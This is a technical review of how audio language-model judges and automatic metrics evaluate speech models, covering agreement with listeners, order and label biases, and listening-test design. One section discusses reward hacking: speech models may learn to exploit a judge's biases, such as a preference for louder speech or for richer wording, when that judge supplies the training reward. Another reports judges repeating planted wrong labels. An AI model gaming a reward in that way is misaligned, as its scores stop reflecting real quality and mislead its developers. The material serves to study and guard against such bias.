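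In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well audio judges agreed with people on meaning and sound separately. Two dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, each generated about eight spoken replies to each of 40 prompts. People rated the meaning from a transcript and the delivery from the audio, both on a scale of 1 to 5. Five audio judges rated the same replies. The table gives the average rank correlation between the judges' ratings and people's ratings among replies to the same prompt.

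| Judge | VITA-Audio, meaning / sound | Kimi-Audio, meaning / sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.20 |

Every judge was much better at ranking replies by meaning than by sound. This is unfortunate because a text model can already judge meaning from a transcript. Part of the gap arose because the replies differed less in sound than in meaning. Among replies to the same prompt, people's ratings had a standard deviation of about one point for meaning but only 0.6 to 0.7 for sound.

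The judges' average scores also differed from people's, and by different amounts for different models. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sound of VITA-Audio's replies 0.50 points higher than people did, but Kimi-Audio's 0.14 points lower. Using its ratings to compare the two models would therefore introduce an error of 0.64 points, which is larger than many real improvements. Gemini 3 Pro rated both models' sound about a point lower than people did. A new version of a judge can therefore shift every score, so the evaluator has to rescore the old recordings with it before comparing results.

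*SpeechCritic* deals with dubbing. Its raters were twenty native Japanese speakers who also understand English. For each pair, they heard an English sentence and two Japanese versions, chose the better version overall, and then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed. Most pairs had three raters. Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority's overall choice on 71.3% of pairs. On the separate properties, it answered "tie" only 19.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people.

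The researchers used 315 pairs with human labels to test which automatic measurements predicted listeners' verdicts. Speaker similarity helped predict verdicts about the speaker, and the difference in arousal (how excited or calm a voice sounds) helped predict those about emotion. Duration and loudness patterns helped with timing, and character error rate helped with pronunciation. The researchers rejected UTMOS, DNSMOS and NISQA as guides to audio faults. A simple statistical model turned each useful measurement into probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B", and Gemini received these probabilities as hints along with the audio.

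The hints raised Gemini's agreement on the separate properties from 42.3% to 48.5%, measured by an F1 score averaged over the three possible answers. Its overall choices did not detectably change. Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 further pairs, and the researchers used most of these to train a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The best version agreed with people's overall choices 73.9% of the time. The untrained model agreed only 13.1% of the time, largely because it often answered "tie" when the instructions did not allow it.

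### What 70% agreement is worth

In *SpeechCritic*, 160 of the test pairs with exactly three raters had unanimous votes and 116 had votes split two to one. A rater picked at random agrees with the majority every time on a unanimous pair and two times in three on a split one, or about 86% of the time overall. That is a fairer benchmark for the judge than 100%, although it slightly overstates human agreement because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

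The best trained judge agreed with the majority on 73.9% of pairs on average, with 85.9% agreement on the clear pairs and 56.9% on the split ones. It was useful when the difference was obvious but hardly better than a coin toss when it was not. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore mean getting three in ten clear cases wrong if every pair in the test were unanimous, but would be slightly better than a typical rater if every pair had a two-to-one vote.

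People will probably disagree on many pairs of clips from neighbouring checkpoints. An evaluator should therefore get at least three human votes on each test pair and report the judge's agreement with those votes separately for unanimous and split pairs.

### Swapping the order and planting a wrong label

A judge's agreement with people does not show that it bases its verdicts on the audio. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, July 2026) tested six judges by changing things that should not affect a verdict based on sound.

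In the first tests, the judge heard each pair of recordings in both orders, with the two recordings joined into one audio file. One test paired clean speech with very noisy speech, and another used pairs that listeners had rated at least one point apart for naturalness. In a third, the judge also heard a reference speaker and had to pick which of the two recordings was of the same person. The first figure in each cell is how often the judge picked the same position in both orders, and the second is how often it picked the right recording.

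| Judge | Clean or noisy | More natural | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% / 98% | 42% / 69% | 17% / 88% |
| GPT-Audio | 97% / 51% | 76% / 52% | 82% / 51% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38% / 26% | 55% / 58% | 49% / 64% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% / 50% | 87% / 53% | 100% / 50% |
| Voxtral Small | 60% / 60% | 87% / 48% | 80% / 51% |

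Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the recording in the same position every time, whatever the recordings contained. Gemini 3 Flash was far better, but its choice on naturalness still depended on the order of the recordings in 42% of pairs. Such a choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so those pairs average 50% correct, and the model must have been right about 83% of the time on the rest. Treating the order-dependent answers as ties therefore makes the remaining verdicts much more accurate, though there are fewer of them.

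Swapping the order does not catch every failure. When Qwen3-Omni-Instruct made the same choice between clean and noisy speech in both orders, it picked the noisy recording nearly nine times in ten. An evaluator can catch such consistent errors by including a few dozen pairs with an obvious answer.

These pairs need to use the same file format as the real test. Gemini 3 Flash picked the same position in 17% of pairs when it received the speaker recordings as one joined file, and in 100% when it received them as separate files.

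The researchers also gave the judges wrong labels. In one test, each of 240 acted recordings expressed one of eight emotions and came with a written description that included an incorrect emotion, supposedly from a classifier. Gemini 3 Flash identified 47% of the emotions correctly from the audio alone, but only 10% with the wrong label. GPT-Audio fell from 29% to zero. Audio Flamingo 3 retained the most accuracy, falling from 68% to 38%.

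In another test, the prompt included the wrong emotion as a reference label. GPT-Audio repeated the label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the rubric. A judge that ignored the label and guessed would repeat it about 14% of the time. When asked which language a recording was in, five of the six judges followed a wrong reference label no more often than chance. Wrong labels seem to influence judges most when the correct answer is hard to hear.

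Evaluators often supply such labels, for example by telling the judge which emotion the model was supposed to express. To test whether the labels bias the judge, they can give wrong labels for a small sample and count how often the judge repeats them. If the judge often repeats them, evaluators should remove the labels from the prompt.

Evaluators can also test a judge by removing the audio. With only a written transcript and basic details about the speaker, five of the six judges named the language correctly at least 96% of the time, so a high score on that task does not show that a judge can process audio. For emotional fit, an evaluator can send only the transcripts of the prompt and both continuations. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge is probably relying on the words.

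### Keeping the words and changing the tone

A judge may recognise a speaker's tone of voice but fail to use it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested this with 189 utterances, each spoken in two emotions and paired with two spoken replies, one suited to each emotion. The user's words and the two replies stayed the same, so the correct choice depended only on the user's tone.

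A judge that always prefers the more sympathetic reply will be right for one tone and wrong for the other, and so score 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2% with a plain instruction and 65.3% when told to focus on emotion and prosody. No other judge scored above 60.1%. This test was also hard for people. Seven students who had no part in the research scored between 54% and 72%, so Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical student.

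In a second test, the user became frustrated at one of two points in the conversation, and the right reply depended on which of the assistant's mistakes had caused the frustration. This time the human annotators scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while the best judge scored 54.5%. The judges failed to hear, or failed to use, something that was obvious to people.

The judges then heard both versions of the user's speech and matched each to its reply. On the single utterances, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 65.3% to 91.0%. Under a standard model of listening errors, the extra evidence from hearing both versions would raise the score only to about 71%. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the matching format, which prevents a judge from choosing its favourite reply both times.

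Miller and colleagues also checked the steps separately. Gemini 3 Pro failed the complete task on 26% of the items where it could both name the emotion and choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. Passing an emotion-recognition test is therefore not enough to qualify a model as a judge.

An evaluator can run the same test using recordings of an actor saying one sentence in two tones, with a suitable continuation for each. The score to report is how often the judge picks the right continuation for both recordings. A judge that ignores the tone and always picks the same continuation scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

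An evaluator could also use the matching format to test the speech model itself. The model continues a happy and a sad version of the same prompt, and the judge matches each continuation to its prompt. A score near 50% over many prompts would suggest that the model ignores the speaker's mood, provided that the judge has already passed the same test on real speech. The transcripts need a separate check because the words alone may reveal the answer.

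### Changing loudness, wording and emotion

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) looked for qualities that make judges favor a recording even when the question is about something else. Two Gemini models and four judges built for speech compared pairs of recordings, one of which had been changed. Fifteen people compared a sample of the same pairs. The table shows how often the changed recording won, with ties counted as half a win.

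| Changed recording | Average of five judges (range) | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% (54–62%) | 61% |
| Richer wording of the same meaning | 71% (57–85%) | 55% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% (33–56%) | 22% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% (47–60%) | 41% |

For the loudness test, the researchers changed only the volume of 80 synthetic recordings. People favoured the louder version as much as the model judges did, so the problem lies more in the comparison than in the judges. The original recordings were also quiet, at 7 decibels below the level used in the emotion test, and a 3-decibel increase had little effect. The remedy is to bring every recording to the same loudness before judging, as one would for human listeners.

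The wording test compared 149 short sentences with fuller versions of the same meaning, spoken by the same synthetic voice. Model judges preferred the fuller versions 71% of the time, although people had no clear preference. Length alone did not explain this, because short versions padded with silence or played twice won less than half the time against the originals. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it only reduced its preference for the fuller versions from 70.1% to 69.5%.

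This bias is a serious problem for continuations because each model generates its own text. A judge asked only about naturalness may favour the model with the more interesting text. To check for this, the evaluator can compute the win rate separately for pairs whose transcripts have similar word counts and ratings. If a model's advantage disappears on these pairs, the judge was probably responding to the text. If both models can also read aloud, the evaluator can have them read the same sentence.

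Some judges also react strongly to silence. UniSRM, one of the specialised judges, chose a recording with an extra second of silence at each end only 7% of the time, though its ratings of the same recordings on their own hardly changed. Huo and colleagues recommend trimming silence from both ends. With continuations, the evaluator should record how much was trimmed, since a long silence after the prompt may be a flaw in the model's output.

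The emotion test used 800 recordings in which ten people read the same 20 sentences in four styles. Listeners marked down the sad versions even more than the judges did, so the judges' low scores for sadness are not a bias unique to them. However, three of the five judges scored happy speech significantly higher than neutral speech, while listeners leaned towards neutral.

The researchers asked which recording was better without asking whether it suited a situation. If the prompt is sad, a judge that hears only the continuation may penalise a model for matching its emotion. In one example, a judge gave a neutral reading of a sentence 9 out of 10 and a sad reading of the same sentence 2 out of 10, describing the sad voice as "flat and robotic". The judge should therefore hear the prompt too, and the evaluator should test the judge on sad prompts followed by sad and happy continuations.

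The judges' written explanations do little to reveal these biases. Loudness changed UniSRM's choices, but fewer than 1% of its explanations mentioned loudness, while all of them used general words such as "prosody" or "quality". *SpeechCritic* also warns that people tended to like one judge's longer, more detailed explanations, mainly when at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

Newer models have replaced many of the judges in these audits, so the exact rates may be out of date. The tests need only a few hundred queries and are worth repeating whenever the judge or its instructions change.

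### When the judge becomes a training reward

Developers also use judges to train speech models. The speech model generates several responses, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. GSRM ("generative speech reward model", 2026) is a judge intended for this purpose. According to *SpeechCritic*, GSRM belongs to a group of specialised judges trained on large collections of human preferences or expert ratings, and it bases its assessments partly on structured acoustic evidence.

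A judge's biases matter much more in training than in evaluation. A slight preference for louder speech might change a few verdicts in a comparison, but when the judge provides the reward, that preference applies at every training step, and the model's speech can keep getting louder without getting better. The same could happen with richer wording or a cheerful tone. Huang and Toda's badly damaged recordings with high UTMOS scores are an extreme example of scores that don't reflect quality.

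Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores as the reward for training VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Among VITA-Audio's replies to the same prompt, the rank correlation between Gemini's scores and human ratings was only 0.15 for sound, compared with 0.50 for meaning. Most of what the model learned about sound from such a reward would therefore be noise. Assuming ratings are roughly normal, choosing the reply Gemini scored highest out of eight would raise human ratings by about 0.1 points for sound and about 0.7 for meaning.

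VITA-Audio generates text tokens alongside its speech tokens, so the researchers could apply the reward to both or to the text alone. The table shows the results on VStyle, a test of expressive speech scored from 1 to 5.

| Training of VITA-Audio | Expressiveness |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| Fixed pairs of good and bad replies, all tokens | 1.22 |
| Fixed pairs, text tokens only | 2.56 |
| Reward on newly generated replies, all tokens | 2.43 |
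| Reward on newly generated replies, text tokens only | 2.56 |
| Text-only reward combined with imitation of example speech | 2.91 |

The collapse to 1.22 shows that a weak signal spread over thousands of speech tokens can damage a voice. The model was not exploiting its judge, because the judge's score fell too. Chen and colleagues cite *RRPO* (2025), a paper on emotional text-to-speech, as evidence that models can learn to exploit a reward through misleading acoustic cues, but they do not document a case in their own models.

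VStyle's official judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the reward, so the rise to 2.91 could partly reflect that model's scoring biases. A blind listening test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. On 80 items with three raters each, people found the trained model more natural than the original in 66% of cases and less natural in 20%.

Training with rewards can also make a judge worse at whatever the reward leaves out. *SpeechCritic* trained its small judge with rewards that gave no credit for correctly calling a tie on an individual property. The judge's agreement with people rose from 69.5% to 71.8% on overall choices but fell from 52.4% to 47.6% on individual properties.

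As with speaker similarity and UTMOS, the final evaluation needs a different judge from the one used in training, preferably from another developer, though the two may share some biases. Plotting the loudness, length, speaking rate and pitch of the output throughout training also helps. If the reward keeps rising while one of these drifts steadily away from its value in real speech, someone should listen to the recordings before training continues.

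## Checking the measures against a small listening test

A published correlation between a measure and listeners' judgments was calculated on other recordings, so it may not hold for a new speech language model, which has different faults and probably a narrower range of quality. Two large comparisons show how much the agreement depends on the kind of speech and the kind of fault. An evaluator can check the agreement for the new model with a few dozen listeners.

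### Sixteen measures on four kinds of speech

TTSDS2 compares collections of generated speech with collections of real speech. To test it, Minixhofer and colleagues ran it and 16 other measures on the output of 20 text-to-speech systems. All the systems imitated the same speakers saying the same words, taken from clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos, and recordings of children talking to a virtual tutor. For each of these four kinds of speech, 50 listeners rated the output's naturalness, compared it with real speech, and judged how well it matched the speaker's voice.

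The table shows the rank correlations of nine of the measures with the naturalness ratings. The last column averages each measure's correlations with all three ratings on all four kinds of speech. RawNet3 is a speaker-embedding network, and SQUIM predicts opinion scores using a real recording with different words as an additional input.

| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children | Average of all 12 |
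|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| RawNet3 speaker similarity | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| SQUIM | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| DNSMOS | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| NISQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Mel-cepstral distortion | −0.46 | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.31 | −0.42 |
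| Word error rate | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.24 |

UTMOS is moderately useful on clean audiobooks but useless on YouTube speech. Speaker similarity is more useful on YouTube speech, where its agreement with listeners rises to 0.85 from 0.36 on audiobooks. This is possibly because systems that handle unfamiliar voices poorly both fail to match the voice and sound less natural. An evaluator who relied on the audiobook results would therefore choose a poor measure for conversational speech.

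The last two measures measure error, so their correlations with listeners' judgments should be negative. Word error rate correlates only weakly, at −0.11 to −0.45. Mel-cepstral distortion does better on average than any predictor that works without a reference, but it requires a matching reference.

The researchers were testing their own measure, TTSDS2, but had fixed its features before comparing it with any ratings. The main evidence for TTSDS2 is its consistency, since all 12 of its correlations are at least 0.50. Its lead in any single column is less certain. With only 20 systems, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.90, which includes SQUIM's 0.68. When the researchers analysed the three harder kinds of speech together, RawNet3 had a slightly higher correlation than TTSDS2, at 0.73 to 0.72.

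All 20 systems read a given text, so these figures don't show how the measures perform on free continuations. The latest round of the main competition for opinion-score predictors doesn't show this either. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tracks for enhanced speech, emotional text-to-speech and codec-based synthesis.

### Ten kinds of fault

A correlation with naturalness ratings also doesn't show which faults a measure responds to. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Naturalness* with 860 synthetic recordings and ten qualities, from correct speech sounds to a consistent voice. They introduced faults deliberately. Three linguists marked each recording as faulty or fault-free on each quality, and the majority mark was used. For each quality, the researchers kept 46 to 128 recordings, half of them faulty.

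They then tested four opinion-score predictors and four audio judges. Some predictors have several outputs or versions, so the predictors gave eight scores in all. The table shows three of these measures, with correlations that differ significantly from zero in bold. For the Gemini figures, the prompt covered only naturalness and included the transcript. The linguists' agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

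| Quality | How the researchers made the fault | Linguists' agreement | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | Wrong phonetic spelling | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.03 | **0.41** |
| Stress within words | Wrong phonetic spelling | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.05 | **0.31** |
| Phrase boundaries | Misplaced commas | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.10 | **0.28** |
| Stress within sentences | Quotation marks around minor words | 0.66 | **0.20** | 0.14 | **0.23** |
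| Suitable emotion | Wrong emotion setting | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Intonation | Edited audio | 0.47 | **0.29** | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Speaking rate | Edited audio | 0.71 | **0.39** | **0.24** | 0.12 |
| Expressiveness | Edited audio | 0.46 | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0.17 |
| Same speaker throughout | Edited audio | 0.71 | 0.05 | −0.04 | **0.25** |
| Possible for a human voice | Edited audio | 0.71 | **0.31** | **0.38** | 0.24 |

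No predictor significantly detected wrong sounds, misplaced word stress or bad phrase boundaries, and the predictors' 24 correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.18. The Gemini judges did best on faults in single words, but neither of the two Gemini models detected these faults when the naturalness prompt left out the transcript.

The correlations are Kendall's tau, and their maximum differs between the two kinds of evaluator. The judges answered "faulty" or "fault-free", so a perfect judge would score 1. The predictors gave continuous scores, and when half the recordings are faulty, a perfect predictor can reach only about 0.71. UTMOSv2's 0.39 on speaking rate is therefore better than it looks. It means that a randomly chosen fault-free recording would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one about 78% of the time.

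How the researchers made the faults probably explains part of the pattern. They made the word and boundary faults by changing the text, so the synthesizer produced clean audio with the wrong pronunciation or phrasing. They made the intonation and speaking-rate faults by altering finished recordings, which can leave traces that a predictor detects. UTMOSv2's 0.29 on intonation therefore doesn't contradict the Japanese study in which wrong pitch accents hardly changed its scores, because the synthesizer in that study produced the accents itself.

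Some negative correlations were also significant. Audiobox's production-quality score correlated negatively with speaker consistency (−0.38), so recordings that faded from one voice into another tended to score higher than those that kept one voice.

Changing the judges' instructions improved only some results. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 0.08 to 0.44 on word stress when given a description of all ten qualities but no transcript. When the researchers asked for ten separate scores, two of the four judges gave nearly every recording full marks. Asking about one quality at a time helped Gemini 3.5 Flash reach 0.46 on unsuitable emotion with a transcript, but no judge became reliable on all ten qualities.

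The linguists agreed least on expressiveness and intonation, so some of the low correlations there may reflect uncertain labels. On recordings where all three linguists agreed, NISQA's correlation for expressiveness rose from 0.35 to 0.64, close to the maximum, but those recordings may also have had more obvious faults.

Because the errors were deliberate, the study does not show how often these faults occur in ordinary output. Bamgbose and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how well the measures detect faults, since a measure that misses a planted error will probably miss a subtler natural one. As a quick first check, an evaluator can plant the relevant fault in a few dozen recordings and see whether the score changes. People need to confirm that the faults are present, because a synthesizer sometimes pronounces a deliberately misspelled word correctly.

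### Designing the test

A measure that passes this check still has to rank real models correctly. The models in the validation test should be about as close in quality as those the evaluator will later compare, because including an old model that produces babble would inflate the correlation.

Ten checkpoints from one training run are a poor choice too. Suppose listeners' ratings rise steadily from 2.8 to 3.4 over the run, and the recordings also get slightly louder at each checkpoint. Loudness would have a perfect rank correlation with the ratings even if listeners didn't care about it. A mix of checkpoints from several runs, with different data, tokenizers or sampling settings, is better. If only one run is available, the evaluator can correlate changes in the measure between consecutive checkpoints with the corresponding changes in the ratings.

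A workable test might have ten models continue the same 30 prompts, which gives 300 recordings. Thirty listeners would each rate five recordings from every model, arranged so that each recording gets five ratings. That makes 1,500 ratings, or 150 per model. At 17 cents a rating, as in the TTSDS2 test, the test would cost about $255. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis that recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for a listening test.

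The prompts should be a random sample of those used in the full evaluation. The recordings should have the same loudness and similar lengths. All the models have to be in one test, since Cooper and Yamagishi showed that a system's ratings depend on which other systems are in the test.

Listeners should judge one quality at a time, the one the measure is supposed to track. To check a speaker-similarity score, the evaluator might ask, "Could the prompt and the continuation be the same person?" A separate group can judge emotional fit. If the evaluator compares naturalness ratings with an emotion score, a low correlation could just mean that other faults mattered more to listeners.

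A short pilot will show whether listeners understand the question. Bamgbose and colleagues tried 50 recordings first and rewrote their guidelines after discussing the disagreements. They had planned three levels for several qualities, but the linguists couldn't reliably tell the two lower levels apart, so the final labels had only two.

With only two models, comparing them directly is more reliable than rating them separately. Camp and colleagues repeated 113 listening tests within about a year. The results of direct comparisons correlated at 0.98 with their repeats, while the differences between separately rated systems correlated at 0.84. With many models, the evaluator can use the results so far to choose each new pair. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, found that such methods recover a ranking with fewer comparisons, but tested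 them only on simulated data.

### Agreement by model and by recording

The evaluator should calculate the correlation between the measure and the listeners' ratings at both the system level and the recording level. The system-level correlation shows whether the measure can rank models. The recording-level correlation matters if the measure will be used to pick the best of several continuations or to find faulty ones.

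Pooling recordings from all the models can make the correlation between a measure and listeners' ratings misleading. *Ready to Speak* (2026) tests a simple score for how well a text suits being read aloud. Fourteen people rated 20 utterances from each of four systems. The rank correlation was 0.84 across all 80 recordings, but 0.74, 0.74, 0.54 and 0.13 within the individual systems. Part of the pooled correlation came from differences between systems. The lowest value was for texts written by people, nearly all of which got high scores and high ratings, so there were few differences to rank. It is best to calculate the correlation within each model and then average the results.

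The listeners' consistency limits both figures. To estimate that consistency, the evaluator can randomly split the listeners into two groups and correlate the two groups' average scores.

A predictor with a high system-level correlation can still be wrong about many pairs of systems. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) compares six predictors with listeners' ratings of 23 speech-enhancement systems, which remove noise and other distortions. For each of the 253 pairs of systems, the paper checks whether the predictor's scores and the listeners' ratings give the same result: one system is better, the other is better, or the two are within 0.125 points of each other. The best predictor, UniVERSA-Ext, had a rank correlation of 0.94 but disagreed with the listeners on about 23% of pairs. UTMOS and DistillMOS had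 very different correlations, 0.90 and 0.76, yet each agreed with the listeners on about 73% of pairs.

Some of the disagreements may be cases where only the predicted scores or only the human scores were tied. The researchers used the same threshold to define a tie for both, so a predictor whose scores fall in a narrow range will produce too many ties even if its ranking is right. An evaluator should count these cases separately from those where the predictor and the listeners preferred different checkpoints, since choosing the worse checkpoint is the more serious mistake.

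The next step is to repeat the system-level calculation without the best and worst models, because they can account for much of the correlation. In the TTSDS2 results, the published scores and naturalness ratings of the 20 systems, averaged over the four kinds of speech, have a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation falls to 0.19 without the five systems that listeners rated highest and the five they rated lowest. The remaining ten have ratings between 2.77 and 3.22, with margins of error of about 0.15 points, so some of the drop comes from noise in the ratings. The drop still matters because most decisions during development involve models this close together.

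### How many models are enough

The number of models limits what a system-level correlation can show, however many people listen. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a measure unrelated to quality has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the listeners' order exactly and the same chance of reversing it. The probability of a perfect correlation in either direction is therefore 1.7%. Swapping two neighbouring models in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9, and the probability of a result at least that strong in either direction is 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit. A correlation across five models is therefore significant only if the ranking is perfect, and a correlation across four models can't be significant at all.

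An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The table gives the smallest correlation that differs from zero at the 5% level, and the interval around an observed correlation of 0.7.

| Models | Smallest significant rank correlation | Interval around 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
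| 8 | 0.74 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

Even with 20 models, the interval for the correlation is wide. A correlation above zero is also a low standard, since a measure with a true correlation of 0.4 would still put many pairs of models in the wrong order. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* warns against treating two systems as equivalent just because a test found no significant difference, and the same caution applies when comparing two measures.

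Trying many measures also makes a false positive more likely. If 16 useless measures each have a 5% chance of reaching significance, the chance that at least one does is as high as 56%. The evaluator should choose one or two measures before looking at the ratings, or choose the best on one set of models and confirm it on another.

The formula accounts only for the choice of models. The choice of listeners and prompts adds uncertainty too, which the evaluator can estimate by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on random redraws of the data:

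1. Draw 30 listeners at random from the original 30, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 30 prompts in the same way, and keep every model's continuation of each prompt drawn.
3. Recalculate the models' average ratings and automatic scores from these listeners and prompts, counting repeats, and then the correlation.
4. Do this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

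Redrawing whole listeners matters because one person's ratings resemble one another, as when a strict listener marks down every recording. In Camp and colleagues' repeated tests, a system's mean opinion score changed by 0.068 points on average. Redrawing listeners gave an estimate of 0.069, while the usual formula, which treats every rating as independent, gave only 0.024.

This bootstrap keeps the ten models fixed, so a narrow range means that new listeners and prompts would probably give a similar correlation for those models. The measure may still not work on a model outside this set.

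### Combining a few ratings with many automatic scores

The ratings from a validation test can also improve later comparisons, for example if they are used to further train an existing opinion-score predictor. Kusunoki and colleagues tested this on speech. They first used a small dataset of conversations recorded in noisy rooms, with five systems, and trained each predictor on 300 rated recordings. The figures are the percentages of system pairs for which the predictor's result matched the listeners'.

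| Predictor | Before | After, systems and speakers in training data | After, new systems and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 66% | 98% | 86% |
| UTMOS | 9% | 88% | 64% |
| DistillMOS | 49% | 99% | 44% |
| NISQA | 41% | 86% | 40% |

The gains are large when the predictor has trained on other recordings from the same systems and speakers. They are much less dependable for new systems and speakers, and two predictors got slightly worse. On the dataset with 23 systems, training with 1,000 ratings raised SCOREQ from 74% to 83% for new systems and speakers, but lowered DistillMOS from 73% to 70%. A new checkpoint of a familiar model probably falls between the two cases, so the evaluator should hold back a few models from the training data and test the adapted predictor on them.

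The ratings needn't come from a large group. *Resource-Efficient Fine-Tuning Strategies for Automatic MOS Prediction in Text-to-Speech for Low-Resource Languages* (2023) found that a predictor trained on one listener's ratings ranked systems better than one trained on everyone's, though its absolute scores were worse. The paper suggests that having one person rate every system helped, so a single colleague's ratings are a reasonable start.

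Another approach leaves the measure unchanged and uses the ratings to correct it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. They tested it on machine translation, not speech, but the arithmetic is the same. Listeners rate two models on a random sample of prompts, and the automatic measure scores both models on those prompts and many others. The estimated difference in quality is

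$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average difference in listeners' ratings, $\bar f$ is the average difference in automatic scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the automatic scores get.

Suppose listeners rate the new checkpoint 0.20 points higher than the old one on 100 prompts. Its automatic score is 0.30 higher on the same prompts, but only 0.10 higher on 2,000 others. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimated difference is 0.5 × 0.10 + (0.20 − 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.10. This is lower than the listeners' 0.20 because the 100 prompts happened to suit the new checkpoint.

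If the measure always gives one model an extra half point, that bias is in both automatic averages and cancels out. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even with a poor measure, though a poor measure saves few ratings. With many unrated prompts and the best $\lambda$, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation, across prompts, between the difference in listener ratings and the difference in automatic scores.

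For speech, the savings would probably be modest at present. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash's scores had correlations of 0.29 and 0.51 with people's ratings of sound. If differences in its scores correlated similarly with differences in people's ratings, using it would save about 8% or 26% of the human ratings.
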